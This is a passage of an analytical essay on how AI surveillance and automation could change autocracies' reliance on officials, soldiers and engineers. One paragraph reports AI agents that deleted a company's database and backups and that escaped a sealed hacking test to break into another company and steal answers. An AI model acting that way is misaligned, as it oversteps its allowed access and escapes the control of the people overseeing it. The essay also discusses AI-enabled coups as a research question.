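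The theory does not require a lawless state, because a ruler with councils, ministries and professional officials can still decide how good their advice will be. Svolik's account of personal rule explains why nobody can stop such a ruler. This theory adds a reason why the people around him may not see the need to.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from dull advisers to disasters. In the model, a ruler with more to lose hires a duller adviser because doing so makes the ruler less likely to fall. His risk of falling is 7.9% with the 80% adviser and 10.6% with the 90% adviser. He makes more mistakes overall with the duller adviser (about 20% of the time instead of 15%), but most of them are needless precautions. The argument that links dull advisers to wars and famines is less formal. It is that the ruler also consults the same people on matters where nobody is plotting against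 him, and there a dull adviser is wrong more often. Egorov and Sonin think this is how the great blunders happen, from Nicholas II's entry into the First World War to the invasion of Ukraine.

That is plausible, but it assumes that a ruler cannot fill security posts with loyal but incompetent people and other posts with experts. Some rulers have done this. Stalin terrorized his officials, yet Soviet physicists built an atomic bomb under his rule.

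### If AI makes repression more effective

The model does not include the resources that repression requires, so it cannot directly show what happens if AI reduces them. The closest thing it includes is the effectiveness of repression, meaning the chance that killing a rival leaves the ruler without a challenger in the next period. Surveillance that found new opponents before they could organize would raise that chance.

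Better tools of repression make the milder kind of autocracy, in which rivals spare one another, harder to sustain. Killing a rival now brings more safety, so some rulers who would have spared him no longer do. Rulers who already repress choose even less competent advisers, although better tools might be expected to make them feel safer. The tools make holding power more valuable while losing it remains just as deadly, so these rulers have more to lose. Where rivals continue to spare one another, the tools don't affect the quality of advisers.

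For a ruler who already kills his rivals, then, AI surveillance leads to longer periods between challenges and to worse advice. The predictions of more durable regimes and more erratic rulers both come true, for the same reason. But this assumes that he uses the technology only against his opponents and still relies on human advisers.

### Watching officials

In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that autocrats can escape the trade-off between loyalty and competence by using AI either to monitor their subordinates more closely or to replace them.

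Suppose we add to Egorov and Sonin's model the assumption that software catches half of all lies in time for the ruler to take his precaution and punish the liar. In the example above, the perfect adviser would then need a reward of more than 7 to betray the ruler, up from more than 1, and the ruler's chance of falling would drop from 16.4% to about 2.5%. The most competent adviser would become the safest of the four, so even software that misses half of all lies would remove the ruler's reason to hire a fool.

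Disloyalty may be much harder for software to detect than theft. In China, a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged about 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Stealing public money usually leaves a trace, such as a payment to a relative or a house the official can't afford, but a minister who has privately decided that the ruler will lose power may leave none. Software can detect changes in whom he meets or how he spends money, but he may have innocent reasons for both.

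Local governments began to roll Zero Trust back in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. The obvious explanation is that it exposed too many corrupt officials whom local authorities needed to run their counties. It may instead have accused too many innocent officials, a danger that Anastasopoulos and Lian see in any such system. They expect regimes to swing between tightening and sudden loosening, which they call "threshold whiplash", and they use China as their main example. The number of officials flagged does not show how many were guilty, so it is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

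In either case, the officials could push back because the state still needed their work. That protection would weaken as AI improved. A county that could replace its accountants with AI would have much less reason to listen to their complaints about being watched.

### Replacing officials

In March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Gunitsky and Schneier contrast her with the newer presenters at the state network RT, some of whom are not real people and will not protest on air. Margarita Simonyan, who runs RT, said in October 2024 that AI had generated their faces and voices. She later listed their advantages, including that they need no salary and that nobody will arrest them.

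Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

These are statements of intent, and their targets may be a poor measure of how much a ruler depends on his officials. Most government work is routine, such as issuing permits and paying pensions, and the people who do it rarely overthrow rulers. A state could automate half of its operations and leave every dangerous minister in his post, or automate very few and end the ruler's reliance on the handful of people he fears most.

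Replacing an adviser with software goes further than watching him, because it removes the motive for treachery. In the model, competence makes an adviser more likely to betray the ruler only because the next ruler might reward him. If software has nothing to gain from the next ruler, better judgement doesn't make it more likely to deceive the current one, so he can use the most accurate system available. Amodei calls an AI strategist a "virtual Bismarck". Otto von Bismarck was so useful to Kaiser Wilhelm I that he could get his way by threatening to resign, whereas software could give advice of the same quality without any such threat.

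Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* applies this reasoning to the whole state. A leader today needs the cooperation of many thousands of officials, who can resign, leak documents or carry out an order so slowly that it fails. If AI systems did their work, the leader could insist that the systems obey him personally rather than the law or their institution. Because developers can copy one trained system into any number of posts, he would need to secure its loyalty only once.

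The ruler would also no longer have to share the proceeds of power to buy loyalty. An AI workforce of the kind Forethought describes would not switch sides for a challenger's offer, so he could spend the money on whatever he liked.

Even with AI as capable as Forethought assumes, a ruler could replace his officials only if they let him. While he automates a ministry, the people he intends to replace still run it and can see what is coming. They might sabotage the project, or decide that a risky coup now is better than no chance of one later. Gradual replacement would make such resistance less likely, for the same reason that the allies in Svolik's account let modest power grabs pass.

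### The engineers

The main objection is that a ruler who replaces his officials with AI still depends on the people who run it. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the guards of the Roman emperors. The Praetorian Guard abandoned Nero in 68 AD, which ended his rule, and in 193 it auctioned the throne to the highest bidder.

Engineers build, maintain and retrain the AI systems, and the ruler understands too little of this work to check it. The engineers decide which warnings reach him and what counts as a threat. If they had made a deal with a challenger, they could delay an alert by a few hours or let a camera network fail during the coup, which would be less visible than storming the palace.

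In Egorov and Sonin's terms, the chief engineer is an extremely competent vizier. He knows better than anyone how vulnerable the ruler is, because he runs the system that measures it. The ruler could hire a worse engineer, but then the system might not work.

Russia offers some evidence of how much a government will do to keep such people. When IT specialists began to leave the country after February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidized their mortgages. It also excused them from the mobilization that September. Gunitsky and Schneier's reasoning explains why it would favour so many people when any one system needs only a few: a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need and cannot quickly train new ones, so it has to keep the whole pool. But Russia also needed programmers for its banks, factories and war. The concessions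 show that programmers were valuable, not that they had power over the ruler.

This objection weakens as AI improves. Writing and checking software is already one of AI's strongest skills, and a ruler could use one system to inspect the work of the engineers who maintain another. The fewer engineers he needs, the more closely he can watch them and the more generously he can pay them. But five people can conspire more easily than five hundred, and if they are hard to replace, they can demand a great deal. The danger from engineers probably gets worse before it goes away, which would happen only when AI could maintain and retrain itself under instructions from the ruler alone.

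### Foreign suppliers

Most autocracies cannot build the most capable AI systems, so they will have to rent them from companies in the United States or China. The UAE's flagship project is a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

A government that replaces officials with a foreign company's AI model can lose access to it suddenly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its Fable model. Three days later, as Schneier recounts, the US government used its export-control powers to prohibit foreign nationals from using it. The company could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone, and the government did not lift the controls until 30 June. A foreign ministry that had handed its work to the model would have had nobody to do that work for two and a half weeks.

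Some rulers, however, have chosen to depend on foreigners. The Byzantine emperors recruited their Varangian Guard from Scandinavia partly because its members had no relatives at court and no stake in local feuds. An American company is likewise a poor partner for an Emirati prince who wants to take power. Renting AI from abroad may protect a ruler from his own elite while giving a foreign government leverage over him. A ruler who fears his cousins more than he fears Washington could reasonably accept that.

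Better AI does little to weaken this objection and may even strengthen it, since a ruler who has replaced his officials with AI cannot call them back when the service stops. His position depends more on whether he can get good AI that nobody else can switch off. Some companies publish capable models that anyone can download, and a government with enough computer chips could run one without permission. The United States and China have the strongest domestic AI industries, so their governments have less to fear from foreign suppliers. In China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models, but the Communist Party has many ways to discipline them.

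### The AI systems themselves

Even a ruler who had dealt with his engineers and suppliers would depend on the AI systems doing what he meant. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes cases in which AI systems did not do what their users meant. In April 2026, an AI agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all of its backups. In July, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside a sealed environment, and the model got out onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. Both agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, but by means their users never wanted.

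An autocrat might suffer more from such failures than a company does. He has silenced most of the journalists, judges and opponents who would notice an automated ministry behaving strangely, and the official who might have quietly corrected it no longer works there.

Using many copies of one AI system makes this worse. Ten thousand copies might all misread an order in the same way on the same day, which ten thousand different officials would not do. Copying also removes the protection that Egorov and Sonin find in a council, which depends on traitors being unsure of one another. If one copy had a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty, the others would have it too. A ruler could use systems from several developers, but he would then have to worry about several suppliers.

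Greater capability does not answer this objection, because an agent with more skill and authority can do more damage when it goes wrong. The ruler also needs AI whose behaviour he can predict and verify. If AI systems came to have aims of their own, he would again face the full trade-off between loyalty and competence, since the most capable adviser would be the most dangerous. If developers learn to make AI reliably obedient, the objection fails and Forethought's argument becomes much stronger. Research that makes AI do what its users want would then be as useful to an autocrat as to anyone else.

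Lian's point about henchmen is separate because it concerns people who use force. A ruler could automate every desk job in the capital and still need them.

### Traitors and objectors

A ruler who monitors or replaces his officials gets rid of some who would have betrayed him for their own advantage, which mainly affects how long he stays in power. He also gets rid of officials who had no wish to overthrow him but would have argued with a bad order, leaked it or failed to carry it out, and their loss mainly affects what he does with his power.

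In Egorov and Sonin's model, an adviser can be disloyal only by betraying the ruler. The adviser either tells the truth or lies, and nobody can stop the ruler once he has decided. The model can therefore show why AI might give a ruler better information, but not what happens when he no longer needs people who could refuse his orders.

Maria Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI is making them easier to observe, since governments collect more data on their staff and can now merge records that used to sit in separate systems. A leader with illiberal aims can find the officials he considers disloyal and punish them in large numbers. Nagawa draws on both democracies and autocracies, and she proposes updating the laws that protect officials' independence.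 That could help where courts still constrain the government. An established autocrat can ignore such laws, so his officials' main protection has always been that he could not see everything.

In March 1945 Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and railways so that the Allies could not use them. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked with industrialists and local officials to obstruct the order, and much of the infrastructure Germans would need to survive the next winter remained standing. Speer had served the regime loyally and very competently for years, and he later exaggerated his part in the obstruction. He could sabotage the order only because Hitler relied on people to carry it out and could not watch them all. A monitoring system might have reported Speer's journeys within hours, and an obedient AI in his place would have carried out the order.

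Officials also obstruct good orders, often to protect their bribes or budgets. The people Zero Trust caught embezzling were serving themselves rather than the public. A system that made officials obey would probably improve government on most days by reducing theft and delays. But it would also remove an obstacle to the rare order that nobody should carry out, so government could become more erratic even as it improved on average.

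AI advisers would not necessarily make up for the loss. An accurate system could warn a ruler that his plan would cause a famine, and that might be enough if he was simply misinformed. If he wanted to go ahead anyway, the system could do nothing more, whereas a minister could resign or take his objections to colleagues, as Khrushchev's ministers eventually did. Better advice would not prevent mistakes that come from vanity or cruelty, and an obedient workforce would carry them out efficiently.

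Developers could give AI some of the objector's role by training it to refuse certain orders. Forethought similarly recommends that developers and governments ensure AI systems will not help anyone seize power illegally. The rule would bind an autocrat only while someone else controlled the system's training, because otherwise he could train the refusals out.

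## Soldiers and police who may refuse orders

A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd has to decide in seconds, in front of witnesses, whether to obey, while an official can obstruct an order for weeks without anybody noticing. The soldier is also armed, and a ruler whose soldiers no longer obey him has very little left to protect him.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler from his enemies is also strong enough to remove him, but weakening it may leave him unprotected. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Svolik argues that it is most severe for rulers who use soldiers against their own people. A ruler who cannot put down protests without the army has to give it money, weapons and some independence, which its officers can then use to extract more from him or replace him.

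In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev used a formal model to argue that political scientists had overstated the danger a strong army poses to its own ruler. Officers who overthrow a ruler in the middle of a war inherit the war, so a dangerous enemy gives them a reason to stay loyal. In their model, the risk arises when a ruler has built up the army to meet a threat that its commanders privately think is small. The argument fits a foreign invasion better than a peaceful uprising, because officers who let a crowd bring down the president do not have to fight the crowd afterwards and may keep their jobs under the next government.

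### The price of coup-proofing

Many autocrats respond to the dilemma with coup-proofing, arranging the security forces so that no part can seize power. They split the forces into rival organizations, give the top posts to relatives or members of their own sect, and rotate commanders before they can build a following. Some hire foreigners, as the Byzantine emperors did. Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* gives two examples from the Gulf. Bahrain staffs its police mostly with Pakistanis and bars its Shia citizens from the security services. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, an American military contractor, to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts.

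In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), a study of security forces in 110 countries, the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers with rival armed forces, but that these rulers faced just as many attempts. Creating a new rival force even made an attempt more likely for a while, presumably because existing officers understood that it was meant to keep them in check.

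Coup-proofing also produces armies that fight badly. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares how units from North and South Vietnam and from both sides of the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88 promoted officers, trained, made decisions in the field and communicated with one another. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers, limits large exercises, makes commanders ask the capital for permission and keeps them from communicating directly with one another. An army needs more or less the opposite to coordinate tanks, artillery and infantry in a moving battle.

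Iraq is Talmadge's most useful case because the same ruler tried both approaches. Saddam Hussein began the war with Iran with a thoroughly coup-proofed army. It fought poorly for years, even though Iran's army had lost many of its officers to revolutionary purges. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, he decided that losing the war was a bigger danger than a coup. He allowed part of his army, chiefly the Republican Guard, to promote competent officers, rehearse large operations and make decisions on the spot. In April 1988 those units retook Faw in less than two days. The reforms were not the only reason, since Iraq also had nerve gas and American intelligence by then, and Iran was exhausted. But Talmadge finds that units left under the old rules kept fighting badly, and factors that affected the whole army can't easily explain that difference.

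### Defections and the success of uprisings

Refusal matters most when a large part of the public is already protesting. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if the security forces defected, which the book defines as a large-scale breakdown in carrying out the regime's orders rather than a few desertions.

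That number multiplies the odds of success, not the probability. If campaigns without defections succeed 40% of the time, their odds are two to three. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives about 31 to one, or a 97% chance of success. Defections still have a very large effect, but many campaigns succeed without them.

It is much less clear that defections cause the success. Soldiers risk a court martial if they refuse to shoot and the regime survives, or a trial if they obey and it falls. Troops therefore tend to abandon governments that are already losing, so defection and success would be strongly correlated even if defection had no effect. The data record whether troops defected during a campaign, but not whether the regime could still have won before they did. Individual cases are more useful for judging that, because historians can reconstruct the order of events.

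### Leipzig and Tunis

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and its leader, Erich Honecker, had praised China's massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square four months earlier. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions but could not get a clear answer. He then told the forces to pull back, and his superiors in Berlin approved this only after the march had passed, according to Mary Elise Sarotte's *The Collapse* (2014). Honecker lost his post nine days after the march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month after it.

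This is good evidence that restraint can help to bring down a regime, since in early October few people thought East Germany was finished. But Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks, which made a crackdown riskier than it would have been ten years earlier. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty, but this was not exactly a mutiny, because an official made the decisive choice. He had to answer for the result and did not want to order a bloodbath on his own authority.

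Tunisia's uprising of 2010–11 looks more like a case of defection from a regime that was already failing. Police shot protesters for weeks, and an official inquiry later put the uprising's death toll at 338. The army did not join in. Many accounts say that its commander, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to fire, though later ones cast doubt on whether he received one. On 14 January 2011, with a huge crowd outside the interior ministry, the head of an anti-terrorist police unit detained the president's in-laws at Tunis airport without authorization. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia that evening.

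Coup-proofing contributed to Ben Ali's fall. He had favoured the police and kept the army small, poor and out of politics. Risa Brooks argues in *Abandoned at the Palace* (2013) that its officers therefore had little to gain from saving him and would have risked their good reputation by trying. A ruler who weakens and neglects the army to prevent a coup may also leave it with no reason to rescue him.

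### Iran in January 2026

Iran's rulers had avoided that mistake. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, founded in 1979 to defend the revolution, is separate from the regular army and has its own intelligence service, extensive businesses and volunteer militia. Its commanders could expect to lose their wealth, and perhaps their lives, if the regime fell.

Protests in Iran began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces and more than 200 cities, according to a summary by the Center for Human Rights in Iran (2026) of findings from a United Nations fact-finding mission. The mission found that security forces fired into crowds with shotguns and rifles, sometimes from rooftops, and witnesses described people shot from behind as they ran. The mission concluded that many of the abuses were crimes against humanity. If any units refused to fire, they were too few to stop the killing.

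Nobody has established how many people died. On 21 January the government announced 3,117 deaths and said "armed terrorist groups" had killed 2,427 of them, but it gave no details about the other 690. In February HRANA, the news agency of Human Rights Activists in Iran, counted 7,002 deaths, including 214 security personnel, with another 11,730 cases under review (Human Rights Activists in Iran, *US-based rights group says Iran death toll tops 7,000*). The Associated Press could not independently confirm HRANA's figure but said the agency had been accurate in earlier rounds of unrest (Gulf News, *Death toll from Iran's crackdown on protests rises beyond 7,000, activists say*).

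Iran Human Rights, a separate group based in Norway, uses a stricter count, limited to victims whose identities it has verified. In September 2026 it put the toll at no fewer than just over 4,200, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language report *More than 4,200 killed in the suppression of Iran's January protests*. The group also found dozens of names in provincial lists and state media that were missing from the list issued by the president's office. Anvari's *36,500 deaths in context* (2026) uses a much higher total published by Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London, which attributes it to internal government reports that outsiders have not been able to check. The UN mission gave no number but had "strong grounds to believe" that the true toll was significantly higher than the official one.

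Even the official figure is several times the 551 deaths that Iran Human Rights counted in the protests of 2022–23. The killing was also concentrated in two days. Of the victims whose date of death Iran Human Rights could establish, 91% died on 8 and 9 January. The authorities cut off the internet on the evening of the 8th, and many who went out the next day did not know how many people had died the night before. The blackout may also have kept soldiers in one city from learning whether soldiers elsewhere were obeying orders.

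The crackdown ended the immediate threat from street protests. Soon afterwards the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. By the April ceasefire, Israel had killed more than 250 officials, including the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and most of the senior military command, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Third Gulf War and Its Aftermath*. The regime survived this too. Izadi (2026), in *The War with Iran Made the IRGC Stronger*, saw little sign of collapse in April and judged that the Guards were becoming more embedded in Iranian politics. In June mediators produced an agreement to end the war, but Tehran rejected it and wrecked the talks in July by attacking ships, according to an analysis from Alhurra. The courts kept punishing protesters. UN investigators counted at least 29 executions between March and August, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

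Saeid Golkar, a political scientist, argues in *Why the IRGC Is the War's Biggest Winner* (2026) that the war completed a change that had been under way for decades. The journal's summary of his essay describes the Guards as having gone from "the regime's chief coercive tool to the regime itself". This is the guardianship dilemma without a coup, since the men who fired in January kept the system alive and, after a foreign air force killed the ruler they had protected, ended up with more power than he had ever meant them to have. If Golkar is right, the shooting in January helped the regime survive but did little for the ruler's own security.

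### The last mile

Iran's authorities had AI-driven street cameras before the uprising, but still needed thousands of armed men to end it. Lian generalizes from this in his last-mile argument, named after the final stage of a parcel's delivery, which is often the most expensive. In a police state, software can pick out a face at a protest and match it to an address, but somebody has to go there, arrest the person and guard the cell. Any of them can arrive late, warn the target, take a bribe or refuse.

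Lian expects the costs to autocrats to rise. Better detection alone would plausibly raise them, because a system that identifies ten times as many opponents gives the police ten times as many visits to make. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a similar bottleneck earlier in the process. If a regime has people check each alert before acting on it, the alerts pile up and the regime loses the speed that made AI attractive.

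China has more surveillance cameras than any other state, but it still relies heavily on people to suppress dissent. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei's view that millions of informers and spies have mattered more than cameras in doing this, and agrees that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. But Weber also shows how a government can punish dissidents without sending anyone, by cancelling their train tickets, stopping their cars from starting or blocking their messages. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly kept depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red.

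A few officials at a computer can impose penalties of this kind without ever seeing the person they are punishing, so the government relies much less on soldiers and police to carry out its orders. But these penalties are most useful before a protest, while its organizers are still trying to reach the square. Cancelling train tickets will not disperse a hundred thousand people who are already there.

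### What machines would have to do

To replace soldiers and police on the street, a regime would need machines that could move through a crowd, climb stairs, open doors and restrain a struggling person without killing him. It would need many of them, because protests can happen in many places at once, as they did in more than 200 cities in Iran. The machines would also have to keep working when the regime shut down the internet, and to use force without waiting for a human operator's decision. A human drone pilot can still refuse orders, though he may find it easier to fire at a figure on a screen than at someone in front of him.

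As far as is publicly known, no government had a robot force by October 2026 that could clear a street and take prisoners without human help. In March 2025 the police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot that works alongside drones, four-legged robots and driverless cars. According to Weber, Chinese police robots could identify suspicious behaviour and give people directions as of October 2025, but could not arrest anyone, under the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber expects robots to make arrests eventually. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes police robots that follow a wanted person until officers arrive, and others that can knock a suspect over or fire a net.

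Military machines are more advanced than police ones, because destroying a target is easier than arresting a person. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with only ground robots and drones, though people controlled them remotely. Some drones can now steer themselves through the last part of an attack after a pilot has chosen the target. Building a drone that attacks anyone in a given area would take fairly little additional technical work.

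Machines could well be able to replace soldiers in a massacre before they can replace police in everyday work. To arrest a particular student, a machine has to recognize, reach and restrain her, and almost none of this is needed to fire into a crowd. A regime could keep using human police for everyday work and reserve armed drones for the two or three days in a decade when it doubts that its soldiers or police will shoot.

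A regime might not need many machines to keep its forces obedient. In a model the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins in a risky act once enough others have done so. In a unit of 100 soldiers, for example, one might refuse to fire whatever happens, a second if he sees one refusal, a third if he sees two, and so on until all 100 refuse. If ten soldiers chosen at random were replaced with machines that always obey, the refusals would stop at the first replaced soldier, and on average only about eight soldiers would refuse. The example is deliberately sensitive to small changes. If 30 soldiers would have refused regardless of the others, ten machines would make much less difference. But it shows why a partly automated force could be far more obedient than its share of machines suggests.

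Automation would also ease the trade-off Talmadge describes between an army that fights well and one that is safe for the ruler. A ruler who fears a coup keeps his officers untrained and isolated because good training and communications would help them plot. He would have no such reason to limit weapons that could not plot, so his army could be both effective and safe, provided nobody else gained control of it. A single commander with the right access could use the whole force against him without persuading any other officers. The ruler could guard against this by requiring several people to approve the force's use, but each of them would then have a veto, and he would again depend on a coalition.

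### Mechanics and manufacturers

Weber points out that police robots need time for charging and maintenance. An autonomous force would need mechanics, armourers and people to move spare parts, as well as software engineers, on whom the ruler would newly depend. Like soldiers, these workers could refuse, but a mechanic who replaces a battery may not know how the drone will later be used, and he never has to face the crowd. A ruler could also hire foreigners to replace mechanics more easily than to replace soldiers.

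Manufacturers can also refuse. In early 2026 Anthropic would not remove safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons from products it supplied to the US Department of Defense. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *From Oversight to Coercion*, a critical commentary, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI may not have accepted every use that Anthropic had ruled out, but a government with several suppliers can look for a more willing one, and an autocrat with a domestic industry could order a company to comply.

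### Massacres and wars

If machines did replace soldiers and police, a ruler could be much more secure. Insiders and popular pressure account for almost nine in ten of the forced exits in Svolik's data, and many of these depended on what armed men were willing to do. A force that never joined a plot and always fired when ordered would protect him against both, though not necessarily against a foreign air force, as Khamenei's death showed.

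The same obedience would remove people who can stop a ruler's worst orders when every adviser has failed. One objector is seldom enough to stop an order. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. The army replaced him, a court martial sent him to prison, and his troops went in under other officers. In Leipzig that October, enough people hesitated that the order to use force against protesters never came. A ruler who expects hesitation may also never give such an order, and historians cannot count the massacres prevented this way.

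Soldiers have a weaker record of stopping wars, perhaps because fighting foreigners troubles them less than shooting their neighbours. In the summer of 1938, General Ludwig Beck, chief of the German army staff, tried to organize a collective resignation of generals against Hitler's plan to attack Czechoslovakia, but he resigned alone. Other officers prepared to launch a coup if Hitler ordered the attack, but Britain and France conceded the territory he wanted at Munich, and the coup never took place. Ordinary soldiers have sometimes had more success than generals. In 1917, after three years of fighting, mass desertion and mutiny helped take Russia out of the First World War.

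Mechanics and factory workers could still refuse to support an automated army. If they stopped work, its drones would run short of parts within weeks or months. That might be soon enough to end a long war, but it would be too late to stop a crackdown like the one in Iran in January, when most of the people killed died within two days.

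## Surveillance of the public

A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd risks having them refuse. Surveillance can spare him that risk by stopping the crowd from forming, and most of the people who run it never have to hurt anyone themselves.

### How surveillance prevents protest

An uprising needs a few organisers to start it and many people willing to join once it looks safe enough. The police can use surveillance to find organisers who are still recruiting, and other people may stay at home if they expect the police to identify them afterwards.

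Digital technology also helps protesters, who can organise through their phones. In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022), Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu describe a game-theoretic model of this contest. They predict that regimes will anticipate such organising and increase preventive repression, which takes place before any protest. They expect autocrats to get better at it as the technology advances.

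Better information may also change how a ruler treats people who have never protested. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) sets out a theory in which a regime's opponents are either radicals, who will organise a protest, or moderates, who may join one. A ruler who cannot tell them apart cannot arrest only the radicals, so he spends money on schools, welfare and other benefits for everybody. This keeps the moderates content and leaves the radicals without followers. Once surveillance shows him who the radicals are, arresting them costs less than providing the benefits, and he can cut the benefits.

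A ruler could also use the information to target favours. Xu doubts that this works on radicals, who are expensive to buy off and may take the money and protest anyway. It might work better on ordinary people. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) describes how Chinese cities that link their databases can grant or withhold bus passes, passports, jobs and access to education.

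Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, which began in 1998. It gave local police a database of residents, a list of people to watch closely, and identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. A second phase added street cameras. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes elsewhere. Local governments with the system spent more on police, prosecutors and courts, arrested more political activists, and spent less on welfare and other public goods.

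The spending results compare about 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, with about 280 others. The ministry had given awards to those 40 prefectures for their work on the first phase, so they may also have been better run in other ways. The arrest results are more convincing, because the ministry spread its 660 pilot counties fairly evenly across the country. But arrests are rare in the data, with about 1.5 activists arrested per county over twelve years.

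If Xu is right, surveillance affects how autocrats govern as well as how long they last. A ruler who provided services only to keep the moderates quiet has less reason to do so once he can arrest the people who would lead them.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test so far of whether AI reduces unrest. They collected 9,267 incidents of unrest in China that news media reported between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition by the police and other security agencies.

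These agencies bought more facial recognition AI after unrest. When incidents of unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes the AI's effect hard to measure, because a simple comparison of prefectures could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests.

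The economists got around this problem by using the weather, which local police do not control. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility helped to predict whether it would also break out in a particular prefecture. The same unrest-prone weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and the same increase in AI and cameras together cut it by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the cause was policing and not a generally modern local government.

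The one-quarter reduction applies only to the extra unrest that comes with certain weather, not to all unrest. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had only slightly fewer incidents, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the economists added all their controls. That comparison may understate AI's effect, since places with more unrest buy more of it. The main estimate is also imprecise. Its basic version is significant only at the 10% level, though it passes the usual 5% threshold when the analysis accounts for population. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats.

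Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Their results are compatible with the rising number of protests that Carrozza and colleagues report, because facial recognition could prevent some protests while unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution cause others.

The study also has some of the best evidence that AI already reduces an autocracy's need for people. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks instead of on patrol.

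### Digital repression and the survival of regimes

Less local unrest does not necessarily make a regime last longer. Frantz and colleagues looked at both outcomes in dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. They built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring, internet filtering and shutdowns. They then examined what happened when a dictatorship's score changed.

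Dictatorships that increased digital repression had a lower risk of protest the following year. They also used more torture and imprisonment, so digital repression seems to have supplemented older methods instead of replacing them. Regimes with more digital repression lasted longer, but the difference was small and not statistically significant, and Frantz and colleagues say they cannot establish whether digital repression caused it.

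Their Cambodian example shows why causation is hard to establish. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people protested. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against the protesters, which might have been enough to cause the decline without the Cyber War Team.

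Ben Ali's Tunisia had the third-highest average score of all the dictatorships in the study, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, and it fell to an uprising in 2011. One case cannot refute an average, but a regime can evidently control the internet about as tightly as any in the world and still be overthrown. The index also measures much that involves no AI, such as internet shutdowns, which a government can impose by telephoning a few companies.

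Frantz and colleagues give a reason to take popular protest more seriously than Svolik's figures suggest. They count whole regimes, whereas Svolik counted individual rulers up to 2008. Between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell, and protests ended 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%. If that shift lasts, a technology that only prevented protest would help autocracies more now than it would have in the 1960s.

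### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to an estimate that Frantz and colleagues cite. Few dictatorships could recruit, train and pay so many people. AI might give any dictatorship similar coverage at a much lower cost.

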